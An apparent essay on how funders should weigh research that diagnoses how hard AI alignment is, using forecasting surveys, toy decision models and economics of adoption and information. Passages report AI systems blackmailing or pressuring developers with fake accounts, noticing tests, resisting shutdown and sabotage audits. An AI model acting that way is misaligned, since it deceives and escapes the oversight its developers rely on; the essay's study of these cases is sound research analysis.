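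OpenAI launched its superalignment project in 2023 to work out within four years how to align superintelligence, and dissolved the team in 2024. The forecasting question about the project was the most informative of the popular ones, but it still scored very low. A project can fail because of money, management or staff departures, so its failure is weak evidence of whether the problem is hard.

The comparison is a fair argument for asking experts what would change their minds, but the individual scores are unreliable. One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.55%. This person gave the event only a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which produced a score of 25%. The other seven superforecasters' scores averaged about 0.5%. The 6.34% also depends heavily on one strong opinion. No difference between two individual questions from the main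 survey was statistically significant.

Eleven concerned experts rated some of the same questions, and their answers relate more closely to alignment difficulty. Their top question, at 14.7%, was whether the world would still have no aligned AGI by 2070. Their second, at 10.2%, was a scenario in which spending on computing power is high, experts agree that alignment is very difficult, and politicians give the problem too little attention. On average, that scenario would multiply the experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 4.2, and the superforecasters' by only 1.3.

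Both of those questions resolve in 2070. The experts' average score was 5.9% for questions resolving after 2030 and only 0.63% for those resolving by 2030. Only four to six experts rated each question, but the gap remained when the researchers removed any one question or expert. If the gap is real, people who worry about alignment expect the most telling evidence to arrive long after funders and governments have to choose. The gap may also be partly an artefact of the questions, since answering "is there an aligned AGI yet?" comes close to answering the ultimate question.

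Several weak signals can together change a forecast substantially. Seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four events, including extinction-level pathogens being feasible and a developer having to shut down a power-seeking AI. Their average estimate would rise about elevenfold if all four events happened and fall by 70% if none did.

### Can language models find the questions?

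Interviewing experts and writing 75 questions takes a lot of work, and the results depend on forecasters predicting their own reactions. Dai and colleagues avoided both problems by having language models propose the cruxes and using a prediction market to score them. They took 293 questions from Polymarket, where the price of a bet on an outcome serves as an estimate of that outcome's probability. Given the same recent news, eight models each proposed one crux per market question that should be settled within a set 30-day period. Another model identified when each crux's answer became known, and the researchers compared the average market price over the day before with the average over the day after.

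Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 0.016 bits per crux. Picking a moment at random from the same period gave 0.007 bits, because prices move anyway, and picking the largest movement in hindsight gave 0.129 bits. Only Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did significantly better than random timing. Scores correlated closely with general capability, so newer models may well do better. The study excluded the newest models because they might have learned the outcomes in training.

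Small differences in a crux's wording had a large effect on its score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, one market question was whether any would be returned by the end of the year. One model's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and it scored 0.135 bits when they arrested two people. Another model's crux required a suspect to be arrested and charged, and it scored only 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, after the market had already reacted. Diagnostic work on alignment could be similarly uninformative if researchers waited for a formal finding that confirmed what everyone in the field already believed.

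The 293 questions were about world events in general. Applying the method to alignment would need a liquid market on how hard alignment is. Traders would also have to trust that someone could eventually resolve the market, but if alignment is very hard, there might be nobody alive to do so.

### What has happened since 2023

According to the institute's summary, most of the questions from the 2023 debate resolve in 2030, so few of the cruxes have a formal answer yet. The question of whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030 has been settled in substance, since AI systems have now solved famous open problems. The concerned group had given this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. By the participants' own account, the result should hardly change their views. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk from AI at 20% if it happened and 24% if it didn't, and the median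 sceptic expected to put it at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't.

Forecasters may underrate how informative near-term signals will be. In the institute's earlier tournament in 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to AI benchmark results that then happened. When progress keeps arriving years early, it weakens one of the sceptics' main arguments, that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, though it doesn't show that they are wrong about catastrophe.

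The evaluators' crux is still open because it requires a finding that models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The Claude Mythos 5 incident, in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer, showed only some of the relevant behaviour. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's models doesn't provide that finding either, since METR attributed the low risk of catastrophe mainly to the models' limited capabilities.

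There is a little evidence on whether participants changed their estimates over time. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of the superforecasters again in early 2024. Five had kept their July 2023 estimates, one had gone from 0.1% to 0.4%, and another had gone from 1% to 4.2%. These changes may have been caused by events or by the exercise of thinking through many scenarios. The figures also predate most of the progress that would test the sceptics' views.

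The two sides seem to disagree less about nearer-term dangers. In a comment on *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive writes that superforecasters and experts have so far been "relatively aligned" on how much AI adds to biological and cyber risks. This fits the idea that they disagree mainly about distant, unprecedented risks, where alignment difficulty matters most.

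### Warning events have two meanings

Experts in the interview study thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning event as without one. This surprised a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, because a disaster caused by AI would be a sign that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into making it safer. The reader thought it far from obvious which effect was larger.

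The 2023 answers show how unstable the balance is. Participants considered "escalating warning shots", two events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. When they spent ten minutes on the question, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. In a version they worked on for about an hour, the figures were 17% and 23%, so they now associated the warning shots with lower risk instead of higher. With 11 people, this reversal could be chance, or they may have thought harder the second time about how the world would respond.

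Regulation has the same ambiguity. A strict new law might reduce the risk, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had become alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants took both effects into account, so we can't tell from their answers whether they thought the law itself would help. The question about having no aligned AGI by 2070 is ambiguous too. Imagining that outcome made experts more worried but superforecasters slightly less worried, perhaps because they took it to mean that nobody had built AGI at all.

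The three-world example shows why this matters for choosing a strategy. An alarm in that example leads the funder to switch to pause advocacy, which succeeds half the time. That success rate would fit an alarm that is a private test result. Suppose instead that the alarm is a public accident that makes governments more willing to act, so that advocacy succeeds 80% of the time in the intermediate and very hard worlds. The chance of a good outcome after the alarm rises from 0.5175 to 0.648.

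| | Private alarm | Public alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the very hard world after the alarm | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a good outcome after the alarm | 0.5175 | 0.648 |
| Information about the outcome, as a share of the maximum | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Average gain from switching to advocacy when it sounds (percentage points) | 2.95 | 5.6 |

The public alarm gives a forecaster only a tenth as much information about the final outcome. But it is an equally good sign of how hard alignment is, and the funder gains almost twice as much by responding to it. Part of that extra gain comes from the change in politics rather than from the information. A survey that asks only about catastrophe can't separate these effects. It would be much more useful to a funder to ask forecasters separately how hard alignment would seem after a signal appeared and how the world would respond.

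### From beliefs to decisions

All three studies measure changes in belief, which may not change any decision. One sceptic in the 2023 debate said that the same policies were warranted whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. For that person, evidence that moved the estimate within that range would have no practical value.

The two studies of AI risk also record how much people say they would change their forecasts, which may differ from how much they actually would. McCaslin and colleagues point out that there is little evidence on how accurate such conditional forecasts are. Many of their forecasters at first gave inconsistent answers, implying that the chance of a particular event happening and extinction following was higher than the chance of extinction overall. Rosenberg and colleagues add that the two camps may picture different events when they read the same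 question. If told that an AI had resisted shutdown, a worried person might imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine something that only technically met the definition.

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from CSET at Georgetown University, recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is both for and against a risk materialising. Two people who both say 25% may react very differently to the same test result if one has weighed years of experiments and the other is guessing. The one who is guessing has more to learn from diagnostic work.

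## Research that makes progress and reveals difficulty at once

Research that tries to solve alignment problems can also produce evidence about how hard alignment is. A team that tries to make a model honest, for example, also learns how hard that is for that model. Economists call it joint production when one process yields two goods, as sheep farming yields wool and meat. To the extent that alignment research works this way, funders don't have to choose between making progress and learning about difficulty. A funder who pays only for direct work still learns something, so the value of dedicated diagnostic work lies only in the evidence it adds to what direct work already provides.

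In 2023, Anthropic set itself two research goals: better techniques for making AI systems safer, and better ways of identifying how safe or unsafe they are. If alignment is very hard, it expected that failure to reach the first goal would be "a key indicator that AI safety is insoluble", and that progress on the second would let it convince others of this. Trying to make AI systems safer would therefore also test how hard alignment is.

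A failed safety technique can warn people that alignment is hard only if they can see the failure. If alignment is very hard but looks easy until very powerful systems exist, Anthropic's techniques would seem to have succeeded. Direct safety work can therefore replace research into how hard alignment is only for problems that cause visible failures.

### From mostly progress to mostly evidence

Anthropic sorts its safety research by whether it mainly aims to make progress on alignment or to reveal how hard alignment is. "Alignment capabilities" research develops training methods such as Constitutional AI. "Alignment science" research studies whether those methods work and whether they will keep working on more capable systems. The company compares the two to a blue team that defends a system and a red team that attacks it. The table orders five kinds of research on the same basis, starting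 with those that mostly produce progress.

| Research | Contribution to alignment | What it can reveal about difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Better-behaved models | How much work a known failure takes to fix, and whether the fix carries over |
| Scalable oversight | Good feedback on work that people can't judge alone | Where human judgement gives out, even with AI help |
| Interpretability | A way to find faults that don't show in behaviour | Whether a well-behaved model is aligned or playing along |
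| Deliberately misaligned models | Practice at detecting and repairing faults | How often detection works when researchers already know the answer |
| Audits | Little, unless developers act on the findings | Whether a particular model has serious faults |

A project's place on the line depends on how researchers run it. Kutasov and colleagues' work on blackmail belongs at the top of the table, since its main purpose was to fix a fault. But they also used the fixes to test explanations of the fault. If some later part of training had been rewarding bad behaviour, reinforcement learning should have undone the improvements. Instead, alignment kept improving during that stage, even in a baseline model that had received none of the new data, which suggested a gap in the safety training.

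Another fix supported the same explanation. When the team varied the instructions in ordinary chat exercises and added descriptions of tools that didn't help with the task, misbehaviour fell substantially. A fault that such a small change can reduce is less worrying than a goal that persists in the model, so the team had both a remedy and some evidence for a world where alignment is easier.

Interpretability research can both make progress on alignment and reveal how hard it is, because it can help settle whether models that appear aligned really are. Anthropic expected that good oversight methods would produce models that appear aligned on even very hard tests, which could mean either a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic. It thought telling these apart would be nearly impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. A smaller version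 of this problem has already come up. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment, but had realised it was being tested, which made the score much weaker evidence of alignment than it seemed.

Researchers learn little about whether misalignment arises naturally by deliberately training misaligned models, but they can use such models to test how far to trust an audit. In Anthropic's *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), researchers trained models to sabotage the company and checked whether its usual audits would catch them. This kind of experiment estimates how often audits catch misaligned models, and without that estimate nobody can say how much confidence a clean audit justifies. The paper tests only overt saboteurs, however, which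 is a large limitation because hidden ones are more likely if alignment is very hard.

Even research that mainly provides evidence about alignment's difficulty has practical uses. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on approaches to alignment research, notes that better detection of misalignment could motivate people to fix it or provide a basis for regulation.

### The alarm that comes free with direct work

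The three-world example compared a funder who had an alarm with one who had no evidence. Suppose instead that direct work already provides a weak alarm, because techniques sometimes fail in ways that reveal how hard alignment is. This alarm sounds in 30% of very hard worlds and 10% of the others. When it sounds, the probability of the very hard world rises from 20% to about 43%, and the funder should switch from technical research to pause advocacy.

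| Source of evidence | Sounds in very hard worlds | Sounds in other worlds | Value (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 |
| Direct work alone | 30% | 10% | 1.15 |
| Direct work plus dedicated diagnosis | 60% | 10% | 2.95 |

Direct work provides the first 1.15 points at no extra cost. Dedicated diagnosis adds 1.8 points, so crediting it with the full 2.95 would overrate it by almost two-thirds. It still supplies most of the total, and a funder who relied on direct work alone would fail to recognize 70% of very hard worlds.

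The free alarm also affects where to start. Without it, technical research gives a chance of a good outcome half a percentage point higher than pause advocacy does. If the alarm comes only from the funder's own research, starting with research and switching to advocacy when the alarm sounds gives a 0.6515 chance of a good outcome, against 0.635 for starting with advocacy. Research is then the better place to start if the probability of the very hard world is below about 26%, compared with 21% without the alarm. This assumes that advocacy works just as well when it begins later, which may be badly wrong.

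### Slow progress has two explanations

A technique can fail because the problem is hard or because the attempt was poor. Suppose a well-run research programme misses its target 90% of the time if alignment is very hard and 50% of the time otherwise. A failure then raises the probability that alignment is very hard from 20% to 31%. Now suppose that half of all programmes are badly run, that these miss their targets 95% of the time however hard alignment is, and that outsiders can't tell which programmes they are. A failure then raises the probability only to 24%.

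What a model learns from documents can depend heavily on how the training is done. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs before its final stages of training. The misaligned documents made it behave worse in situations close to those the documents described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests of chats and agent tasks, the kind of document made little difference.

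Other results suggest that documents can shape a model's values in a lasting way. The benefits of Kutasov and colleagues' documents survived reinforcement learning, and Li and colleagues found that, after a model had read documents about how it should behave, training on simple conversations could improve its conduct in complex agent tasks. The teams used different models, documents and tests, so it isn't clear why the results differ. OpenAI called its negative results early and remained hopeful about other versions of the method. On this evidence, we can learn little about how hard alignment is from the failure of one version.

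Failure is more informative when several capable teams fail. If three well-run programmes with the error rates above fail independently, the probability of the very hard world rises from 20% to about 59%. Failure is also more informative if the team has solved similar but easier problems, which makes incompetence a less likely explanation, or if it wrote down in advance how much progress it would expect in an easy world.

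Fast progress is also ambiguous evidence about how hard alignment is. According to *Returning to ARC*, even people who are optimistic about monitoring AI systems, or about training that doesn't reward attempts to take control, typically expect these methods to fail eventually, once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and many methods may fail at about the same time. Five methods that work well today may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

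### When progress destroys evidence

Visible misbehaviour is both a fault to fix and evidence of how hard alignment is. Fixing it can remove that evidence without removing the cause. Kutasov and colleagues give this as a reason not to train models on scenarios that resemble the blackmail test, warning that such fixes "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general".

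They don't object to all training of this kind. If a model falls for a particular trick that gets round its safeguards, it makes sense to train against it, because the trick is the whole problem. But they considered blackmail a symptom of a much broader failure. Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios like those in the test.

The example shows how quickly the evidence can lose its value. The free alarm gains the funder 6 points multiplied by the share of very hard worlds in which it sounds, and its false alarms cost 0.65 points. At 30%, that gives 1.8 − 0.65 = 1.15. If developers train away some of the most visible failures and the share falls to 20%, the alarm is worth 0.55. At about 11% it is worth nothing, because it sounds almost as often in the other worlds and the funder should ignore it. (Below 2.5%, silence itself becomes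 slightly suspicious, but this is never worth more than 0.15 points.)

These figures assume that false alarms stay at 10%. Good training should reduce them, because many failures in easier worlds have innocent causes, such as gaps in what the training covered. Suppose that broad training cuts false alarms from 10% to 2% and true alarms from 30% to 20%. The alarm now sounds less often, but it is ten times as likely to sound in a very hard world as in any other. It is worth 1.07 points, nearly as much as before. So progress can preserve most of the evidence if it removes the causes of failures instead of the symptoms, but the improved test score doesn't show which of the two a developer has removed.

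In Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, overseers at level 6 penalise signs of deception inside a model. At level 7, researchers provoke misbehaviour in contained systems and don't train it away, so they can learn why it happens. A developer could do some of both by keeping a copy of each model from before a fix, so researchers can keep studying the fault after customers stop seeing it.

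Visible faults also make a system harder to sell. Few people would buy a delivery robot that kept knocking pedestrians over. If alignment is very hard, repairing only the faults that customers notice removes both a warning and a reason not to sell the system.

### Learning by waiting

Some evidence comes from using a technology or watching it for longer, rather than from research. Economists who study AI regulation disagree about which of these two provides more evidence, and so about how fast society should adopt AI. Their models cover harms in general, including misinformation and job losses, but the same disagreement arises over alignment.

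In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for adopting such technologies gradually. In their model, industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time, and some industries that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming, and lowers it by the same amount however few industries have adopted the technology. Society can therefore learn while little is at stake by starting with the industries where the possible damage is smallest.

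In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will lead to a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries using the technology could not give it up. The probability that a disaster is still coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. The best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and in almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities, while a short delay gives up little compared with a very rich future.

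The result assumes that time alone reveals the danger. This is plausible for misuses that people can recognise before a technology is widespread. It is much less plausible for misalignment that appears only in systems nobody has built, because a decade without incidents in weaker systems would be about equally likely whether alignment is easy or very hard. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach people about risks or safe use, and suggest that later work could study experiments in a few industries.

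### Learning by doing

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption and often reaches the opposite conclusion. In its two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out after the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Gans calls this learning by doing and contrasts it with "lab learning", in which tests reveal harms whether or not anyone has adopted the technology.

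Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first, and laboratory tests detect a harm half the time. Without learning, a regulator should adopt AI if the probability of harm is below 25%. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period for an optimist who puts that probability just below 25% and a pessimist who puts it just above. The figures come from Gans's payoff equations rather than the solved formulas, because some of those formulas contain algebra errors in the January 2024 draft.

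| How the regulator learns | Can adoption be reversed? | Optimist (20% chance of harm) | Pessimist (27% chance of harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Either | 100% | 0% |
| By doing | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By doing | No | 69% | 45% |
| In the laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

If adoption is reversible, the pessimist should adopt fully despite the negative expected payoff in the first period, because there is a 73% chance that AI turns out to be safe and the regulator can then use it with confidence. If adoption is irreversible, both regulators should adopt partially, which gives them some chance of a warning while they can still hold back the rest. Laboratory learning never favours faster adoption. When adoption is irreversible, it makes the optimist wait, because the tests may reveal a harm that could not be undone later.

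*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's paper, concludes that the case for a pause rests on what people will learn during it. That is too narrow for alignment, because researchers could also use a pause to develop better techniques. But it is a fair challenge to anyone who wants a pause without a plan for using the time.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also assume that people learn by doing, but in their model people can learn a lot from a small trial. The chance that a trial produces information is (number of users ÷ number needed for certainty)^α, where α is below 1. If certainty takes a million users, a trial with 10,000 people has a 10% chance of being informative when α is 0.5 and a 40% chance when α is 0.2. The first few users add the most information per person, so when a technology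 looks too risky to release, the best response is a limited trial instead of full release or none. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real case.

They also find that developers left to themselves would run larger trials than society should want, because a developer doesn't bear most of the harm to others and, in the model, is more optimistic about the risks. Taxing the harm doesn't solve this when the regulator can't observe what the developer believes. They prefer a two-stage rule in which the regulator first decides whether a system needs a trial, then uses the results to approve or withdraw it.

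Learning by doing makes sense for harms that appear in proportion to use and leave time to respond, but the harms of misalignment might do neither. A system that behaves well while it is weak, or while people are watching, could serve millions of users without showing any sign of misalignment. If the first clear sign is that people have lost control, it is too late to use the information. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a trial has no value if its effects can't be reversed.

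### A speed limit that adapts

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. More of the technology is either better for society or worse. Information can arrive when the firm scales up, when time passes, or only when both have happened, as with a side effect that takes years of use to appear.

The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society would like, because it escapes some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm knows or wants.

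Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It sets that pace as the limit and updates it as new evidence arrives. The firm may scale at any pace up to the limit without charge, but no faster.

In a small example, the technology can be at level 0, 1 or 2 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that the technology is bad. In each period, society gains 1 per level if it is good and loses 3 per level if it is bad. If it is bad, spending the first period at level 1 has a 50% chance of revealing this, while waiting at level 0 has a 25% chance.

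| Plan | Expected gain to society |
|---|---|
| Go straight to level 2 | 0.8 |
| Wait at level 0, then go to level 2 unless there is bad news | 0.7 |
| Start at level 1, then go to level 2 unless there is bad news | 0.9 |

The regulator should therefore cap the technology at level 1 in the first period and raise the cap to 2 in the second if no bad news arrives. A firm that bore only a third of the losses would otherwise start at level 2. But if the firm privately learned at the start that the technology was bad, it would stay at level 0, which the cap allows. If the firm knew from the start whether the technology was bad, society's expected gain under the same cap would be 2.4.

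Theorem 1 is that no rule has a better worst case than the speed limit, however the firm learns and whatever its preferences within the model. The first part of the proof is that no rule can do better than the regulator's own best path if the firm knows only what the regulator knows. The second, harder part is that the speed limit never does worse than that path on average. A firm below the limit is going slowly because it sees a reason for caution, and that reason also justifies going slowly for society, which is more cautious than the firm.

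Theorem 2 shows that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both offers the best worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to replace it. Some other rules, such as certain taxes, can offer the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator would later want to replace them, and the firm might act early to influence the replacement.

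The theorems give the form of the rule but not the level of the limit, which still depends on the regulator's estimate of how likely the technology is to be bad. For AI, that is the disputed question. The theorems also assume that the regulator can measure the level of the technology and enforce the cap, and that there is only one firm, with no rival that might go faster. A firm in a race might ignore a reason for caution, and the argument for Theorem 1 would then no longer apply.

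An extension in the same paper comes closest to joint production. It assumes that a bad technology can become good over time, for example because safety researchers find a solution, and that this is harder at higher levels. Waiting then provides both evidence and time to solve the problem, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best rule.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments now looks premature, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a lot. Their point about learning is fair, since much of the evidence about how well alignment training generalizes comes from models that didn't exist in 2023. The lack of significant harm is a weaker argument, because there would probably have been none by now even if alignment were very hard.

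### Evidence that only stronger systems can provide

Anthropic's 2023 argument for working on frontier models was that researchers need to learn by doing in the laboratory. It expected many serious safety problems to appear only when AI nears human level. It also argued that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, it argued, only work on large models is likely to provide compelling evidence of this.

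The objection to this plan is that gathering the evidence helps create the danger. Anthropic acknowledged the trade-off, but thought that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. As an example of its own restraint, it pointed to the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research before releasing it to the public. Delaying a release limits the harm from use, but it does less to stop rivals from learning what is possible or to protect against a model that is unsafe inside the laboratory.

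In the three-world example, a funder who relies on the free alarm has a 0.6515 chance of a good outcome. Suppose that building a stronger model would double the alarm's detection rate from 30% to 60%, but would also make the very hard world more dangerous, lowering the chance of a good outcome there from 0.10 to 0.05 with technical research and from 0.40 to 0.30 with pause advocacy. The funder's overall chance would rise to 0.6535, so the project would help slightly. If the chance with pause advocacy fell to 0.25 instead, the overall chance would drop to 0.6475, and the project would do harm on average. The better alarm is less valuable because the stronger model makes pause advocacy, the response the alarm is meant to trigger, less likely to succeed.

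Smaller models can provide some of the same evidence with less risk. Anthropic proposed training dangerous traits such as deception into models too weak to do harm, and measuring how these traits change with model size, to help people anticipate sudden changes. It said it did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm. Such measurements can miss a trait that has no weak version, the possibility that most worries people who expect alignment to be very hard.

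Much of the remaining evidence could come from existing frontier models. A researcher with full access to someone else's model could do much of the research on interpretability and new training methods, although Anthropic argued that this work requires developing AI systems in-house because ordinary outside access isn't enough. The argument for building a stronger model is most convincing when the question concerns abilities that no existing model has, which is also when building one is most dangerous.

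## How much effort should go into finding out

Some evidence about alignment difficulty comes free with direct work, but anything beyond that takes people and money away from it. A funder should therefore move effort into diagnostic work until the last unit moved adds as much through better choices as it would have added through direct work. If B is the whole budget and D is the part that goes to diagnosis, the best D satisfies:

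gain from one more unit of diagnosis, at D = gain from one more unit of direct work, at B − D

Direct work stands here for whatever the funder would otherwise pay for, which could include governance work or pause advocacy.

### What raises and lowers the share

A funder somewhat more optimistic than the one in the main example might assign probabilities of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 to the easy, intermediate and very hard worlds. With the same payoffs, technical research then has a 0.710 chance of a good outcome and pause advocacy has a 0.6675 chance, so the two are no longer nearly tied. The table shows what an alarm is worth to this funder in different circumstances.

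| Circumstances | Value of the alarm (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The alarm catches 60% of very hard worlds, with false alarms in 10% of the others | 1.1 |
| The very hard world has a probability of 5% instead of 10% | 0.1 |
| The very hard world has a probability of 20%, as in the main example | 2.95 |
| False alarms occur in only 2% of the other worlds | 1.7 |
| Only half of the effort can change direction | 0.5 |
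| Direct work already catches 30% of very hard worlds for free, and the alarm raises this to 60% without adding false alarms | 0.9 |

How much effort should go into diagnosing the difficulty of alignment depends most on current beliefs, and the share should be largest when those beliefs are split between worlds that call for opposite actions. The share should also be larger when tests are more accurate or take less effort away from direct work. The answer would be worth half as much if it had a 50% chance of arriving too late to act on, or if half of the effort couldn't be redirected.

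### Why a small programme may be worth nothing

This funder starts with a 10% probability that the world is very hard, and should switch to pause advocacy only if that rises above about 21%. A weak alarm won't raise the probability that far. If the alarm catches a share *d* of very hard worlds, responding to it gains 0.10 × 0.30 × *d*, or 3*d* percentage points. Responding to false alarms loses 0.10 × (0.35 × 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.10), or 0.725 points. The alarm is therefore useful only if it catches more than about 24% of very hard worlds. If it catches 60%, the net gain is 1.8 − 0.725, or about 1.1 points.

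Building the alarm also takes budget away from direct work. Suppose each 1% of the budget moved into diagnosis reduces direct progress by 0.05 points and raises the share of very hard worlds caught by five percentage points. That share starts at 10%, where the alarm is no better than chance, and can't go above 60%.

| Budget moved to diagnosis | Very hard worlds caught | Net gain if the very hard world starts at 10% | Net gain if it starts at 20% |
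|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 20% | −0.10 | +0.45 |
| 5% | 35% | +0.08 | +1.20 |
| 10% | 60% | +0.58 | +2.45 |

The more optimistic funder gets nothing from the first 2.8% of the budget and breaks even only at about 4.3%. A funder who applied the marginal rule one step at a time would see a loss at the first step and stop at zero, although 10% is the best choice. The rule finds the right amount only if the funder also compares that amount with spending nothing. If direct work were more productive, so that moving each 1% of the budget away from it lost 0.12 points, the best amount for this funder would drop straight from 10% to zero. In this example, a 3% programme would not be sensible however productive direct work was.

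The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a more general version of this result in 1984. They showed that under certain conditions the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero, even if larger amounts are valuable. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, extend the theorem and explain the two conditions behind it. As the programme grows from nothing, the probabilities of its possible results must change smoothly. The best action must also change smoothly, starting from a single action a₀ that the funder would take whatever the result. Write q′(s | w) for the rate at which the probability of result *s* in world *w* changes when the programme starts. Then:

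marginal value at zero = Σ over w of { p(w) × u(a₀, w) × [ Σ over s of q′(s | w) ] } = 0

The inner sum is zero because the probabilities of all the results add up to 1, so changes in them cancel out. At the start, the programme only changes how often the funder sees each result, and the funder responds to all of them in the same way.

The theorem also covers a funder who can adjust a budget gradually. Near the best division of the budget, small adjustments gain very little. In the simplest case, evidence that justifies half as large an adjustment is worth only a quarter as much. Weak evidence is worth even less to a funder choosing between a few separate strategies, because evidence has no value until it is strong enough to change the choice.

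Radner and Stiglitz concluded, and Chade and Schlee repeat, that buyers won't purchase small quantities of information, that demand jumps when the price falls far enough, and that people tend to specialise in producing it. For alignment, this would favour one well-staffed diagnostic team over spreading the same hours among people who mostly do other work. Chade and Schlee also prove that if the net benefit falls before it rises, it does so on any scale that ranks larger programmes above smaller ones, so measuring the programme in other units doesn't remove the initial fall.

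### When a little information is valuable

The result does not always hold. Chade and Schlee give examples in which each condition fails and a small amount of information is worth having. In one, the decision-maker starts out indifferent between the available actions, so even slight evidence is enough to settle the choice. The funder in the main example is nearly indifferent too, which is why the last column of the table rises almost from the start.

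Suppose instead that a diagnostic project detects only 1% of very hard worlds but never gives a false alarm. It is worth 0.03 points to the more optimistic funder, whereas an alarm that detects 20% of them and has the usual false alarms is worth nothing. An alarm is worth something to this funder only if its likelihood ratio exceeds about 2.4. So a small grant for a project with a small chance of a decisive result, such as a proof that some kind of system can't be aligned, may make more sense than a small grant for another noisy test.

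Repeated measurement is less clear-cut. If the programme consists of independent observations with normally distributed noise, the first ones can be informative enough to have a positive marginal value. But Chade and Schlee construct a decision problem in which each further observation is worth more than the last, so even a programme of this kind can be worth less per observation when it is small than when it is large. They cite a result by Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith that returns must eventually diminish when there are finitely many worlds and actions.

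In *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2007), Michel De Lara and Laurent Gilotte give a condition on the evidence alone that makes the first unit of information worthless, whatever the decision-maker's preferences. When the condition fails, the first unit is valuable for at least one decision. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* finds that after the initial flat stretch, the value of further investigation can start rising faster again at every point where its results begin to change another choice.

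Whitmeyer (2024) offers the most optimistic correction in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. Whitmeyer measures information by how far it is expected to move beliefs, for example by the expected fall in entropy, and lets the decision-maker pick the most useful test of each size. The first unit of information then always has positive value, and each further unit is worth no more than the one before. If someone picks the least useful test of each size instead, the first unit is worthless for almost any starting beliefs.

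The funder's alarm shows how large the difference is. An alarm that catches 20% of very hard worlds, with false alarms in 10% of the others, reduces entropy by about 0.0056 bits and is worth nothing. An alarm that catches only 1.7% but is never false reduces entropy by the same amount and is worth about 0.05 points. Whitmeyer's result is a good reason to choose tests for the decisions they could change, but there is still a case for scale, because even a little information can take a lot of effort to get. A team may need staff, computing power and access to a frontier model before it learns anything, and it may be that nobody knows how to build an alarm that rarely goes off but is never false.

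A small first step can still be worthwhile if it shows whether a large programme would work. Holden Karnofsky's *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century* (2022) suggests one. Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, couldn't easily describe even a hypothetical experiment whose result would substantially change his view of how hard alignment is. He proposed writing down a naive experiment, explaining what is wrong with it, and repeating this until optimists and pessimists agreed that the result would matter. He started with the example of training a model on quick human ratings of its answers and then checking whether people who spent more time on the answers also rated them highly.

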